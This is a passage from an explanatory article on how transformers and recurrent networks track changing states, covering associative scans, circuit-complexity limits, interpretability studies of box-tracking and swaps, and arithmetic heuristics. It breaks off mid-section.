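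The model was almost perfect on new equations once it had seen enough others. It learned to copy earlier answers, including from the same equation with its letters reversed, even though their order affects the answer in some groups. It also learned to recognize the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, and to rule out answers that other equations had already used. With 50 equations to work from, it scored 97 to 100 percent on tests of these methods. It scored only 60 percent when it had to combine several equations to derive a new one, and that skill was the last to improve during training.

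## What can a transformer track without writing steps down?

In the algebra task, the last skill the small transformer learned was combining several equations. State tracking needs the same skill, because the state after eight changes depends on all eight. A transformer that answers without writing steps down must combine all the changes in a fixed number of layers, however many there are.

The most obvious method is to apply one change per layer, which would let a model with 12 layers follow 12 changes. Other methods let the same model follow many more.

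### Combining changes in pairs

An associative scan combines neighbouring changes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one result covers the whole sequence. It works because the order of the changes matters but their grouping doesn't:

(a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = ((a₁a₂)a₃)a₄

Here a₁a₂ means "do a₁, then a₂". Suppose the coin starts in box A, the key in B and the ring in C, and eight swaps follow. In the table, "one left" means every object moves one box to the left, except the object in A, which moves to C. "One right" is the reverse.

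| Round | Changes | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: A with B, then B with C | One left |
| 1 | 3–4: A with C, then A with B | One left |
| 1 | 5–6: A with B, then A with C | One right |
| 1 | 7–8: B with C, twice | No change |
| 2 | 1–4 | One right (two moves left) |
| 2 | 5–8 | One right |
| 3 | 1–8 | One left (two moves right) |

The key therefore ends up in A, the ring in B and the coin in C. Applying the eight swaps one at a time gives the same answer but takes eight steps instead of three.

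The four pairs in round 1 don't depend on each other, so one layer can combine them all. A sequence of n changes needs about log₂(n) rounds, which is 3 for 8 changes, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000. In a transformer, every position can run its own scan. Position 8 would hold the effect of changes 7–8 after one layer, 5–8 after two and 1–8 after three.

If each layer performed one round, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 changes. So if a 12-layer model gets a coin's position wrong after ten swaps, having too few layers isn't the reason.

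A scan follows the rules exactly, but it computes the effects of stretches of changes instead of going through the states in order. Each effect, such as "one right" for changes 5–8, is the same whatever the boxes contained before.

### Where counting is enough

Some problems need even fewer rounds. In the two-box problem, for example, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a network can count all the swaps at once instead of combining them in stages.

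Tracking rearrangements of three boxes takes two counts, as Li and colleagues explain in an appendix. Every rearrangement can be made from moves to the left or right and swaps of A with B. Swapping A with B and then moving everything left has the same effect as moving everything right and then swapping A with B. We can therefore shift all the swaps to the end if we reverse a move's direction each time a swap passes it. We then need only the total of the moves modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing by 3) and the number of swaps modulo 2.

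In the sequence swap, left, swap, left, each swap exchanges A with B. The first left comes after one swap, so it counts as a right. The second comes after two swaps, so it stays a left. The two moves cancel, as do the two swaps, so every object ends up where it started.

This is an exact shortcut. It skips the intermediate states but gives the right answer for every sequence, so it isn't a surface heuristic. The main source on such methods is *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises two findings from that paper. Constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the changes form a solvable group, which roughly means that the problem breaks down into counts like those above. But the shortcuts that trained models learn tend to work at the lengths used in training and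 fail on longer sequences.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows by construction that an idealised transformer can count modulo any prime number in eight layers, however long the text is. The transformer's attention averages over all the positions that match best.

### Why five objects are different

Rearrangements of up to four objects form solvable groups, but rearrangements of five objects don't, and nobody knows a constant-depth shortcut for tracking them. Computer scientists study how hard this problem is by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that process ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

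Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). A gate can take any number of inputs, and a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, lets the circuit count.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input adds only a fixed amount of depth.

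*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that places a transformer's single pass in TC0, a class of problems contained in NC1. The theorem applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers, and the number of bits in each activation can grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

Tracking five objects is in NC1, because a scan needs about log₂(n) rounds and each round takes a small, fixed amount of work. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that this task is also as hard as any other problem in NC1. Any problem in the class, such as evaluating a long expression built from "and", "or" and "not", can be rewritten as a sequence of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects whose overall effect gives the answer.

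Barrington's proof builds an "and" out of four moves: do p, do q, undo p, undo q. Suppose p happens only if one input is true, and q only if the other is. If either doesn't happen, the remaining moves cancel and the order stays the same. If both happen, and p and q are suitably chosen, the five objects end up in a new order. That reordering can then serve as p or q in a larger "and".

With three boxes, this works for only one level. Swapping A with B, B with C, A with B and B with C again moves everything one box to the right. But if p and q are themselves moves to the left or right, the four steps always cancel, so an "and" built from two smaller ones would never change anything. Four boxes allow two levels, and five allow any number.

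If a TC0 circuit could track five objects at every length, it could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that most experts expect constant-depth circuits to be weaker than logarithmic-depth ones, but that nobody has proved it.

### Has anyone settled the question?

*Applicative theories can count* (2026) listed the question as still open in November 2026. An answer might be far off, since researchers don't yet know even whether TC0 circuits can solve everything in NEXP, a class that includes problems vastly harder than tracking five objects. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) listed that as a big open problem in April.

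AI systems have proved several famous results in complexity theory this year, but none of the major ones settles this question. As of October, the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) didn't include an answer. In November, an Anthropic system proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't provide a way to separate traditional complexity classes.

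So the limits on transformers have different standing:

| Statement about a transformer with a fixed number of layers | Status |
|---|---|
| If its numbers have a fixed number of bits, it can't track two boxes through arbitrarily many swaps | Proved |
| If the bits can grow with the logarithm of the length, one pass stays within TC0 | Proved |
| If the bits can grow in that way, it can't track five objects through arbitrarily many changes | True if TC0 and NC1 differ |

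The limit for two boxes follows from results collected in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Transformers with fixed precision can handle, at most, problems in which repeating the same change eventually stops having any effect. Setting a variable to 4 meets this condition because doing it again makes no difference, but swapping two boxes doesn't because each swap reverses the one before. Without a running record to update after each swap, the model has to count the swaps, and a fixed number of bits can't hold the count if the text is long enough.

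All these limits concern sequences of unlimited length. For any fixed maximum length, a model with enough layers can run a scan, so the theorems alone can't explain a failure on 20 swaps.

### Why writing steps down helps

A transformer makes a new pass through its layers for each token it writes, and each pass builds on the earlier ones. A 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore perform up to 1,200 layers of computation in sequence.

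If a model tracks five objects by writing down their arrangement after each change, a table with 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the sequence is, because there are 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible changes. The model needs the same depth for each step but has to write more steps for longer sequences.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that generalizes this. A transformer can handle any task whose states come from a finite set if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the input. It may not need to write a line for every change. A model that can scan eight changes in a single pass could write the state only after every eighth change.

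The result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Extra depth doesn't help a model that applies the wrong rule at each step, as Llama 3.3 70B probably did when + meant subtraction.

### Four ways to follow 100 permutations

To find out which method transformers learn, Li and colleagues trained them on permutations of three and five objects. A permutation could be any rearrangement, not only a swap. For each task, they generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations and set aside a tenth for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model pretrained on general text, and others used larger Pythia models and OpenAI's GPT-2 family.

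The models had to give the arrangement after each permutation in the sequence. Their input contained only the permutations, not their earlier answers, so they couldn't use those answers as written steps.

Li and colleagues predicted what probing and patching would show for each of four possible methods. For patching, they used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation, and restored the original activations in one layer from the first position up to a chosen one. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer shows how far along the sequence information about the first permutation has travelled by that layer.

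| Method | What a probe for the state should find | How much they must restore |
|---|---|---|
| One change per layer | Accuracy rises in a straight line with depth | One more position with each layer |
| All changes at once | Accuracy reaches 100 percent after a fixed number of layers | Only the start before those layers, and everything up to the last position after them |
| Associative scan | Accuracy roughly doubles with each layer | Twice as many positions with each layer |
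| Parity, then a scan | Accuracy roughly doubles with each layer, but a probe for parity reaches 100 percent early | As for a scan if the two sequences have the same parity, and everything if they don't |

In the eight-swap example, a scan moves information about the first swap to position 2 in the first layer, position 4 in the second and position 8 in the third. Restoring only the first three positions after layer 2 would therefore not recover the answer.

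The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the scan and the other matching parity followed by a scan. Probing and patching gave the same classification for each model. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up in different groups.

Nothing suggested that any model applied one change per layer, which isn't surprising, since Pythia-160M has 12 layers and the sequences had 100 changes. No model handled all the changes at once in the three-object task, even though an exact shortcut exists. This second result is more informative because it shows that a network can learn another method even when an easy one is available.

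### Parity first, then the rest

Parity is the odd-or-even value from the box problem. In the eight-swap example it is even, which leaves three of the six possible arrangements: no change, all objects shifted one place left, or all shifted one place right, wrapping around at the ends. A model that guessed among those three would be correct a third of the time, compared with a sixth if it guessed among all six. To pick the correct arrangement reliably, it also has to track how far the objects have shifted.

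With five objects, parity cuts 120 arrangements to 60, so a guess based on it would have a 1 in 60 chance of being right. Parity halves the possibilities in both tasks but leaves far more of them in the second.

Li and colleagues found signs of both parts of the method inside the parity models. In the early layers, some attention heads focused on the odd permutations, whose number determines the parity of the result. Near the last layer of models trained on three objects, the activations for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism. One direction separated odd arrangements from even ones, and the corners of each triangle separated the three arrangements with the same parity.

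The parity models also learned in two phases, first getting the parity right over whole sequences and only later the full arrangement. The scan models improved on parity and arrangement together, and they usually trained faster.

### Which method lasted longer?

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98 percent, separately for the arrangement and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in the scan models, but in the parity models the arrangement failed at a shorter length than the parity.

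The weak part of the parity method was therefore the second stage, which must work out everything except the parity. Li and colleagues suspect that this stage relies partly on memorised cases or further heuristics. Both groups of models probably failed because they learned to combine changes only over the distances that appeared in training. Lack of depth doesn't explain the failures, since a scan over 12 layers could in principle cover thousands of changes.

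Earlier training influenced which method a model learned, but model size had little effect. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only whether the result was odd or even went on to learn the parity method, including Pythia models with ordinary pretraining, which would usually have learned the scan. In another experiment, untrained models first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents that each favoured certain permutations, much as an article about cooking favours certain words. All of these models then learned the scan. Predicting random symbols made no difference, so the structure of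 the documents probably mattered, not just the extra training.

For these comparisons, they classified each model early in training based on how well it handled longer sequences, and didn't repeat the full analysis with probes and patching. The probing and patching patterns are necessary signs of each method but don't prove that a model uses it, and the real mechanism may be messier.

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary prose. Their models were small and had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of one task, with the correct state given after every change, which ordinary text rarely provides.

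### Networks that update a state at every token

Recurrent networks follow the rule s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) more closely than transformers do. They keep a fixed amount of memory and update it after each token, so the number of updates grows with the length of the text, even with a fixed number of layers. Many recent designs use linear updates because these allow parallel training.

A linear update isn't enough by itself. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that early linear designs, such as S4 and Mamba, stay within TC0, as transformers do, while later ones can go further because each token can mix different parts of the memory. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that networks with nonlinear steps only between layers, not between tokens, can't in general track a state over arbitrarily long sequences, however many layers they have.

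Gated DeltaNet, one of the newer designs, updates a memory matrix S as follows:

S(t) = α(I − βkkᵀ)S(t−1) + βkvᵀ

The vector k selects part of the memory, β sets how strongly to change it, v is the new content, and α controls how much of the old memory fades. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory as it is. Suppose the memory holds the contents of two boxes, nothing fades (α = 1) and there is nothing new to write (v = 0). With k = (1, −1)/√2, the part in brackets is:

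- for β = 1, the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), which replaces both contents with their average
- for β = 2, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps them

If β can't exceed 1, this update can blur the two boxes together but can't swap them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that a Gated DeltaNet with fixed precision can track any finite set of states over inputs of any length when β can go up to 2. The same work found that even when β is at most 1, rounding errors can make the network alternate between two values, which lets it tell odd from even. Earlier proofs that this was impossible had assumed exact arithmetic.

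*Yggdrasil* (2026) gives a particularly simple construction for five objects. It represents them by the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, written as a vector v, and updates its memory h by:

h(t) = Πh(t−1) + Πv − v

Here Π is the matrix that applies the current permutation. Adding v to both sides gives h(t) + v = Π(h(t−1) + v), so the update puts the five numbers in their new order. If the first change swaps the first two objects, h becomes (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). All the values are small whole numbers, so no error builds up, however long the sequence is.

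Networks with suitable updates still have trouble learning to use them. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained several recurrent designs on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512. Every design had low accuracy on permutations of five objects, even with the wider range for β.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces StateBench, a benchmark that separates the difficulties more finely, into four levels. Each level corresponds to a way of changing a variable in a program: setting it once, overwriting it, updating it from its own value (x = x + 5), and copying or exchanging values between variables. The tests include sequences of up to about 64,000 changes. Models with recurrent parts kept their accuracy on much longer sequences at the first three levels, but only to a limited extent at the fourth.

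Transformers failed on longer sequences even when each variable changed only once, although in theory they can represent a solution. At the fourth level, they didn't learn the task even at the training lengths. Li and colleagues' transformers learned to track five objects at their training length, so a lack of depth can't be the whole explanation.

The fixed-size memory of recurrent designs is a drawback because it makes them worse at recalling particular details from a long text, which a transformer can look up directly. This is one reason *Olmo Hybrid* combines recurrent and transformer layers.

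StateBench also tested models already trained on general text. Open models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, did well when variables changed only once, lost accuracy when the text overwrote them, and failed completely at the fourth level. Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell as sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. The limits on a single pass don't apply to a model that writes out the state as it goes, so they would not explain its failures.

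## Do models keep a running record as they read a series of changes?

The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on permutations learned to combine changes across their layers. A language model trained on ordinary text was not trained specifically for this task. When it reads "Put the map into Box 2", it could update a record of what every box holds, or it could work out what is in a box only when asked about it. Both methods can give the right answer, so researchers have had to look inside models to see which one they use.

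### Seven boxes

Much of this research uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model has to give the contents afterwards. Here is a shortened example with three boxes:

> The pen is in Box 0, the cup and the key are in Box 1, the hat is in Box 2. Put the map into Box 2. Remove the key from Box 1. Move the pen in Box 0 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the

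The right answer is the hat, the map and the pen. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports scores separately by how many operations affect the box in question. If none do, a model can copy the answer from the opening description, so those cases don't test tracking.

Drożdż and Heilbron recount that models trained only on text failed the boxes task completely, even with 175 billion parameters. The first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code. Among open models, the 2024 study found reliable tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on an extra 500 billion tokens of code. Yet in Drożdż and Heilbron's short stories, a model with only 410 million parameters matched people at choosing the more likely of two continuations. They suspect that the boxes task partly measures the ability to follow something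 like a program.

### Looking for the record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running record in CodeLlama-13B, a code-trained model from Meta, and in Llama 3.1 70B. The models saw no worked examples and had to complete "Box 2 contains the" immediately.

Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". To look for a record of all the boxes, they trained the first set to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of the 100 objects in the dataset. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the prompt asked about. The researchers scored both sets only on objects mentioned in the text.

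In CodeLlama, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for random guessing, while the probes for the box in question reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5. A third set of probes detected with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object. The activations therefore contained something like a list of objects, but the probes could not match each object to its box.

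The score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always predicted "not in this box" would be right about 86 percent of the time if the seven boxes held equally many objects. The figures in the paper's appendix are more useful, since such a probe would find none of the objects that were in the box. The actual probes found 63 percent of them, and 57 percent of the objects they placed in the box were there.

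The model could also keep the record elsewhere. For instance, it might store the contents of Box 2 at the last operation on that box and fetch them later. Tang and colleagues tested this by training probes at the box number in each operation. The probes found only 29 percent of the contents, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually in the box. Most of the readable information about a box appeared after the question had named it.

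Tang and colleagues probed models on problems that the models got right, and found that a box's older and final contents became readable at about the same depth. If the models waited for the question and then replayed the operations in order, one layer after another, the older contents should have been readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant information in parallel.

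Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in another form, as they did with parity in some of Li and colleagues' models. The two models were also bad at the task in this format. CodeLlama rarely recognised empty boxes, and even with those excluded, it gave the exact contents at most 28.5 percent of the time. Llama got between 26 and 56 percent right, depending on the number of operations. With two worked examples, Llama got 91 percent right after one operation and 57 percent after seven. A model that can do the task well might keep a record that these two lacked.

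### Finding an object by its binding

Even if nothing changes, a model has to link the hat to Box 2 rather than Box 0, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model adds the same vector, a binding ID, to its activations for a box and for the object inside it. Prakash and colleagues later described how a model could use such a link through a process they call a lookback. The question about Box 2 produces a pointer that matches an address at the earlier mention of the box or object, and attention copies the information stored there.

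The matching happens inside attention heads. At the current token t, a head computes a query vector q. At each earlier token s, it computes a key vector k, and it compares the two:

match(t, s) = q(t) · k(s) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. The head takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. If a key contains the same binding ID as the query, the match is high, and the head retrieves the object bound to that box.

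Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles "Put the map into Box 2" in much the same way. Some early heads link the map to the box, and later heads at the final "the" locate and retrieve the object. The model uses mostly different early heads for objects in the opening description, but the two sets function similarly.

In problems with a single "put" operation, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91 percent of the time, but it gave the full contents only about 19 percent of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the new one. This mistake would be more likely if the model retrieved objects from separate sentences than if it read them from one up-to-date list.

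### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal needs a different mechanism, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text mentions. Tang and colleagues measured how highly CodeLlama scored an object as the next word, with and without a sentence that removed that object from a box. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, but less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question did not ask about.

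They then trained probes to read whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it, and the probes could do so at both the object's name and the box number. To see which the model used, Tang and colleagues erased the information at each location separately. Erasing it at the object's name, in the early layers, made CodeLlama name the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number made no difference.

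The tag that CodeLlama relies on is therefore attached only to the object. After "Remove the key from Box 1", the model suppresses the key whichever box the question is about. The information at the box number would support the correct rule, but it became harder to read as the list of operations grew, while the tag on the object stayed steady. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may help by splitting a long text into shorter parts, though they did not test this.

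The original benchmark could not reveal the problem because it has only one object of each kind. If the only key is in Box 1 and somebody removes it, no box contains a key. "Gone from Box 1" and "gone everywhere" then give the same answer to every question. The removal tag is therefore an exact method on this benchmark, but it becomes a surface heuristic when problems can include several objects of the same kind.

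Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict three kinds of failure that the benchmark did not cover, then wrote 300 problems of each kind. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how many of those failures disappeared when the researchers erased the tag in the single layer where erasing it worked best.

| Problem | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: failed | Repaired |
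|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| The text removes a pill from Box 0, and Box 3 holds another pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first row probably overstates the problem. A reader told to remove a hat from a box without one might assume the writer got the box number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. The pill problems have no such ambiguity, and CodeLlama still failed more than half of them.

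Erasing the tag repaired far fewer of CodeLlama's failures with the peach. Those problems also require the model to work out that the "put" came after the removal, and erasing the tag gives it no information about order. Llama 3.1 70B failed only about three of its 300 peach problems, so its 50 percent repair rate means little. Its success on the rest is more informative, because it shows that the tag does not always suppress a removed object. In the larger model, the new mention of the peach may be enough to outweigh the tag.

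### Applying a swap after the question

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters handle swaps. Their problems resemble the earlier one with a coin in box A, a key in B and a ring in C. The model reads that the contents of A and B are swapped, then has to answer what is in A.

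A model could rewrite its record straight after the swap, so that A goes with the key and B with the coin. Or it could leave the original bindings alone and keep only the information that A and B have changed places. Suppose the binding IDs of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. When the question names a box with ID k, the model replaces k with ρ(k):

- ρ(0) = 1
- ρ(1) = 0
- ρ(2) = 2

For box A, k is 0 and ρ(0) is 1, so the model fetches the object with ID 1, the key. This is the right answer, even though the model has never stored the new arrangement and the coin still carries A's ID and the key B's.

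Patching in Gemma 2 9B supported this second account. Copying activations at the full stop of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer about the box that the swap problem had asked about. If the model had rewritten its record after the swap, this patch should have changed its answers about all three boxes. Copying activations at the colon where the answer begins had a stronger and more consistent effect on all three. The object's identity also reached the answer from the sentence that first mentioned the object, without passing through an updated record of a box.

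Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. They kept 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model still ranked the right object above the other two 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34 percent, which is about chance with three objects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84 percent with 40 of its 1,024 heads and 99 percent with all of them.

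One group of these heads seems to hold the pointer. When Oh and Demberg copied the attention pattern of those heads from one problem into another, the score of the object at the new location rose by 6.79 points on the model's internal scale. The score of an object that appeared only in the first problem rose by just 0.26, so the copied pattern carried over the location but not the object stored there.

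They also shifted the binding ID in the heads' queries. This moved most of the attention to the other binding in 47 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for a shift in a random direction. When they shifted the matching keys too, the two changes largely cancelled out, as the formula for attention predicts. This did not happen in the Llama models, so their mechanism must differ in some way.

The main experiments used a single swap, and a further test added a second one only as a distraction. A series of swaps is harder to handle on demand. Suppose A swaps with B, then B with C, and the question is about C. The model has to start from the last swap, which leads from C to B, and then use the first, which leads from B to A. The coin was in A at the start, so it is now in C. With n swaps, the box to look up is:

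original box = ρ₁(ρ₂(… ρₙ(k)))

A model that waits for the question has to follow only one box, but it still has to combine every swap that affects that box. If it can't write out intermediate steps, it must do this in a fixed number of layers, so the limits on a single pass still apply.

### Why did the permutation models combine changes?

Unlike Li and colleagues' models, CodeLlama and Llama showed no sign of building up a result from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the wording of the tasks. In the boxes task, the objects appear in the text and every operation names the object it affects, which may make it less necessary for models to work out intermediate states.

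In Tang and colleagues' version of the task, the last sentence that names both an object and a box determines whether the object is in that box. If the sentence is "Move the pen in Box 0 to Box 2", the pen is in Box 2 and not in Box 0, regardless of earlier operations. This rule would also solve all three kinds of problem in the table. Swaps have no such rule, because "swap A with B" doesn't name the coin, and its effect on the coin depends on where the coin already is.

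Training may also matter. Li and colleagues' models were trained to give the arrangement after every change, whereas training on ordinary text doesn't reward a model for tracking the contents of a box that the text never mentions again.

Drożdż and Heilbron's stories could allow a similar shortcut. In the examples they print, the last sentence that mentions an object moving also gives its final location, so Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B could have achieved their near-perfect scores by looking up that sentence. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they can't tell from a model's answers alone which method it uses.

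The shortcut fails if Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The football is now in the garden, but no sentence says so. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories like this to test what Qwen2.5-7B represents at the end of each sentence. A linear probe got the objects' locations right only 42 percent of the time.

Liu also built a decoder that extracted events from each sentence, updated who was where and who held what, and then worked out where the objects were. It scored 98.1 percent with the model's processed output, and 98.5 percent when its input was only the word vectors of each sentence before the model had processed them. The decoder was doing the tracking itself, so its high score doesn't show whether Qwen keeps a record. We would expect the linear probe's low score if Qwen doesn't keep one, although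 the probe could have missed a record in a more complicated form.

### Is a state worked out on demand a tracked state?

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes looking up earlier text from maintaining a state, which it defines as repeatedly updating internal variables as the world changes. By that definition, neither CodeLlama's retrieval nor Gemma's handling of a swap is state tracking.

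But if state tracking only requires applying each change correctly, it doesn't matter when the model applies them. A shopkeeper who adds up the day's receipts when asked gets the same total as one who keeps a running total. By this standard, Gemma's method is state tracking, at least for one swap, because it applies the swap correctly. CodeLlama's removal tag doesn't qualify, because it turns "remove from Box 0" into "remove from every box".

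The two methods differ in practice. Tang and colleagues point out that a running record would make the contents of any box available at once, whereas a model that works on demand has to start again for each question. Its answers may also contradict each other. If it works out Box 0 and Box 3 separately, nothing prevents it from placing the same hat in both.

Computing on demand also works only for what the text determines. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. It answered that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. It could have avoided this contradiction without having chosen a number, because its second answer had already ruled out everything above 40. But if the game depends on a particular secret number that the model hasn't written down, the model can't recover that number from the earlier text.

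Tang and colleagues always put the question last, so the models read every operation before the prompt identified which box to follow. Asking about Box 2 before the first operation would show whether a model keeps a record when the prompt specifies what to record. Both Tang and colleagues and Oh and Demberg tested only small or older open models that answered without a chain of thought. A reasoning model could instead write its record in its chain of thought.

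### Actions that didn't happen

A sentence can name an object and a place without moving the object, as in "Emma does not place the pen on the shelf". A model that looks up the last sentence about the pen will give the shelf as the pen's location unless it accounts for "not".

Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, tested 14 models on short narratives with sentences like this. The prompts contained no examples of step-by-step reasoning. Negated actions reduced accuracy by 23 to 32 percent. The hardest narratives have up to 25 actions, about 40 percent of them negated, and involve up to eight people or other entities. On these, the best models scored below 35 percent, while people scored 86.7 percent. Negation is only one cause of that gap, because the hardest narratives are also longer than the others and require the reader to follow positions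 on a grid.

Sar and colleagues interpret the errors with negation as failures to track the state of the world, but faulty retrieval could equally explain them. The same wrong answer could result if a model kept a running record and wrongly updated it after a negated action, or if it retrieved the action only after reaching the question and missed the "not".

### Boxes in an invented language

Asking for the whole state at once is a harder test, because a model can't track just one box. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind with ChatGPT. The task had ten boxes and ten keys, and each step opened one box and took one key. After several steps, ChatGPT had to mark all 20 facts about the boxes and keys as true or false. In one version, the facts had readable names such as "OPENED(BOX-4)". In the other, they had random names such as "NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)",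 which the instructions explained.

With two worked steps in the prompt, ChatGPT got 92 percent of the individual facts right, whether the names were readable or invented. It got all 20 facts right only 22 percent of the time with readable names and 19 percent with invented ones. Each step changes only two facts, so a model could get most of them right by copying the previous list.

With three worked steps in the prompt, invented names lowered the score for complete lists from 34 to 22 percent, but with five, they raised it from 36 to 52 percent. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so both differences could be due to chance.

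The pattern was clearer when Yang reversed the meanings, for example by making "true" mean that a box was still closed. ChatGPT got 0 to 10 percent of complete lists right with readable names and 12 to 20 percent with invented ones. Invented names did better in all six comparisons. This fits the results on symbol reassignment.

Yang also tried skipping some of the early steps and giving ChatGPT the state they would have produced. With two worked steps, the share of complete lists rose from 22 to 46 percent with readable names and from 19 to 48 percent with invented ones, so the number of steps was a large part of the difficulty. Both a model that has to gather every step at the end and one that updates a running record with occasional mistakes would have this trouble.

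## What does an answer assembled from many small rules look like?

CodeLlama's removal tag is a single rule that gives the right answer on one benchmark and fails outside it. A model could also combine hundreds of partial rules, none of which gives the answer by itself. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics".

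The models were Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. Most of the detail concerns Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 97 percent of additions and 84 percent of multiplications when both numbers were at most 300 and the answer fitted in one token.

### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the final token, the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at that token, and only from layer 16 onwards.

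Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron turns the incoming vector into one number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output. The fixed vector raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers others. Roughly, then, the score of a possible answer r is a sum over neurons:

score(r) = Σ aₙwₙ(r)

Here aₙ is how strongly neuron n fires, and wₙ(r) is how much its fixed vector favours r.

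About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of them, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each one fired for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns:

- **Ranges:** one neuron fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180.
- **Remainders:** another fires when the result is a multiple of 8.
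- **Digits:** another favours sums that end in 64.
- **Equal numbers:** some fire when the two numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0.

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. These often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

A program then checked each neuron against a long list of such patterns and labeled it with any pattern that fit at least 60 percent of the prompts that most activated it. The program gave at least one label to 91 percent of the important neurons. That figure is a little inflated, because some patterns are easy to match. A neuron that fired at random would fit "the first number is even" about half the time, so removing neurons gives better evidence than labeling them.

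### One sum, four rough rules

The following rules are invented, to illustrate how such a mechanism could work. Suppose the problem is 47 + 38, and each rule adds one point to every answer it allows:

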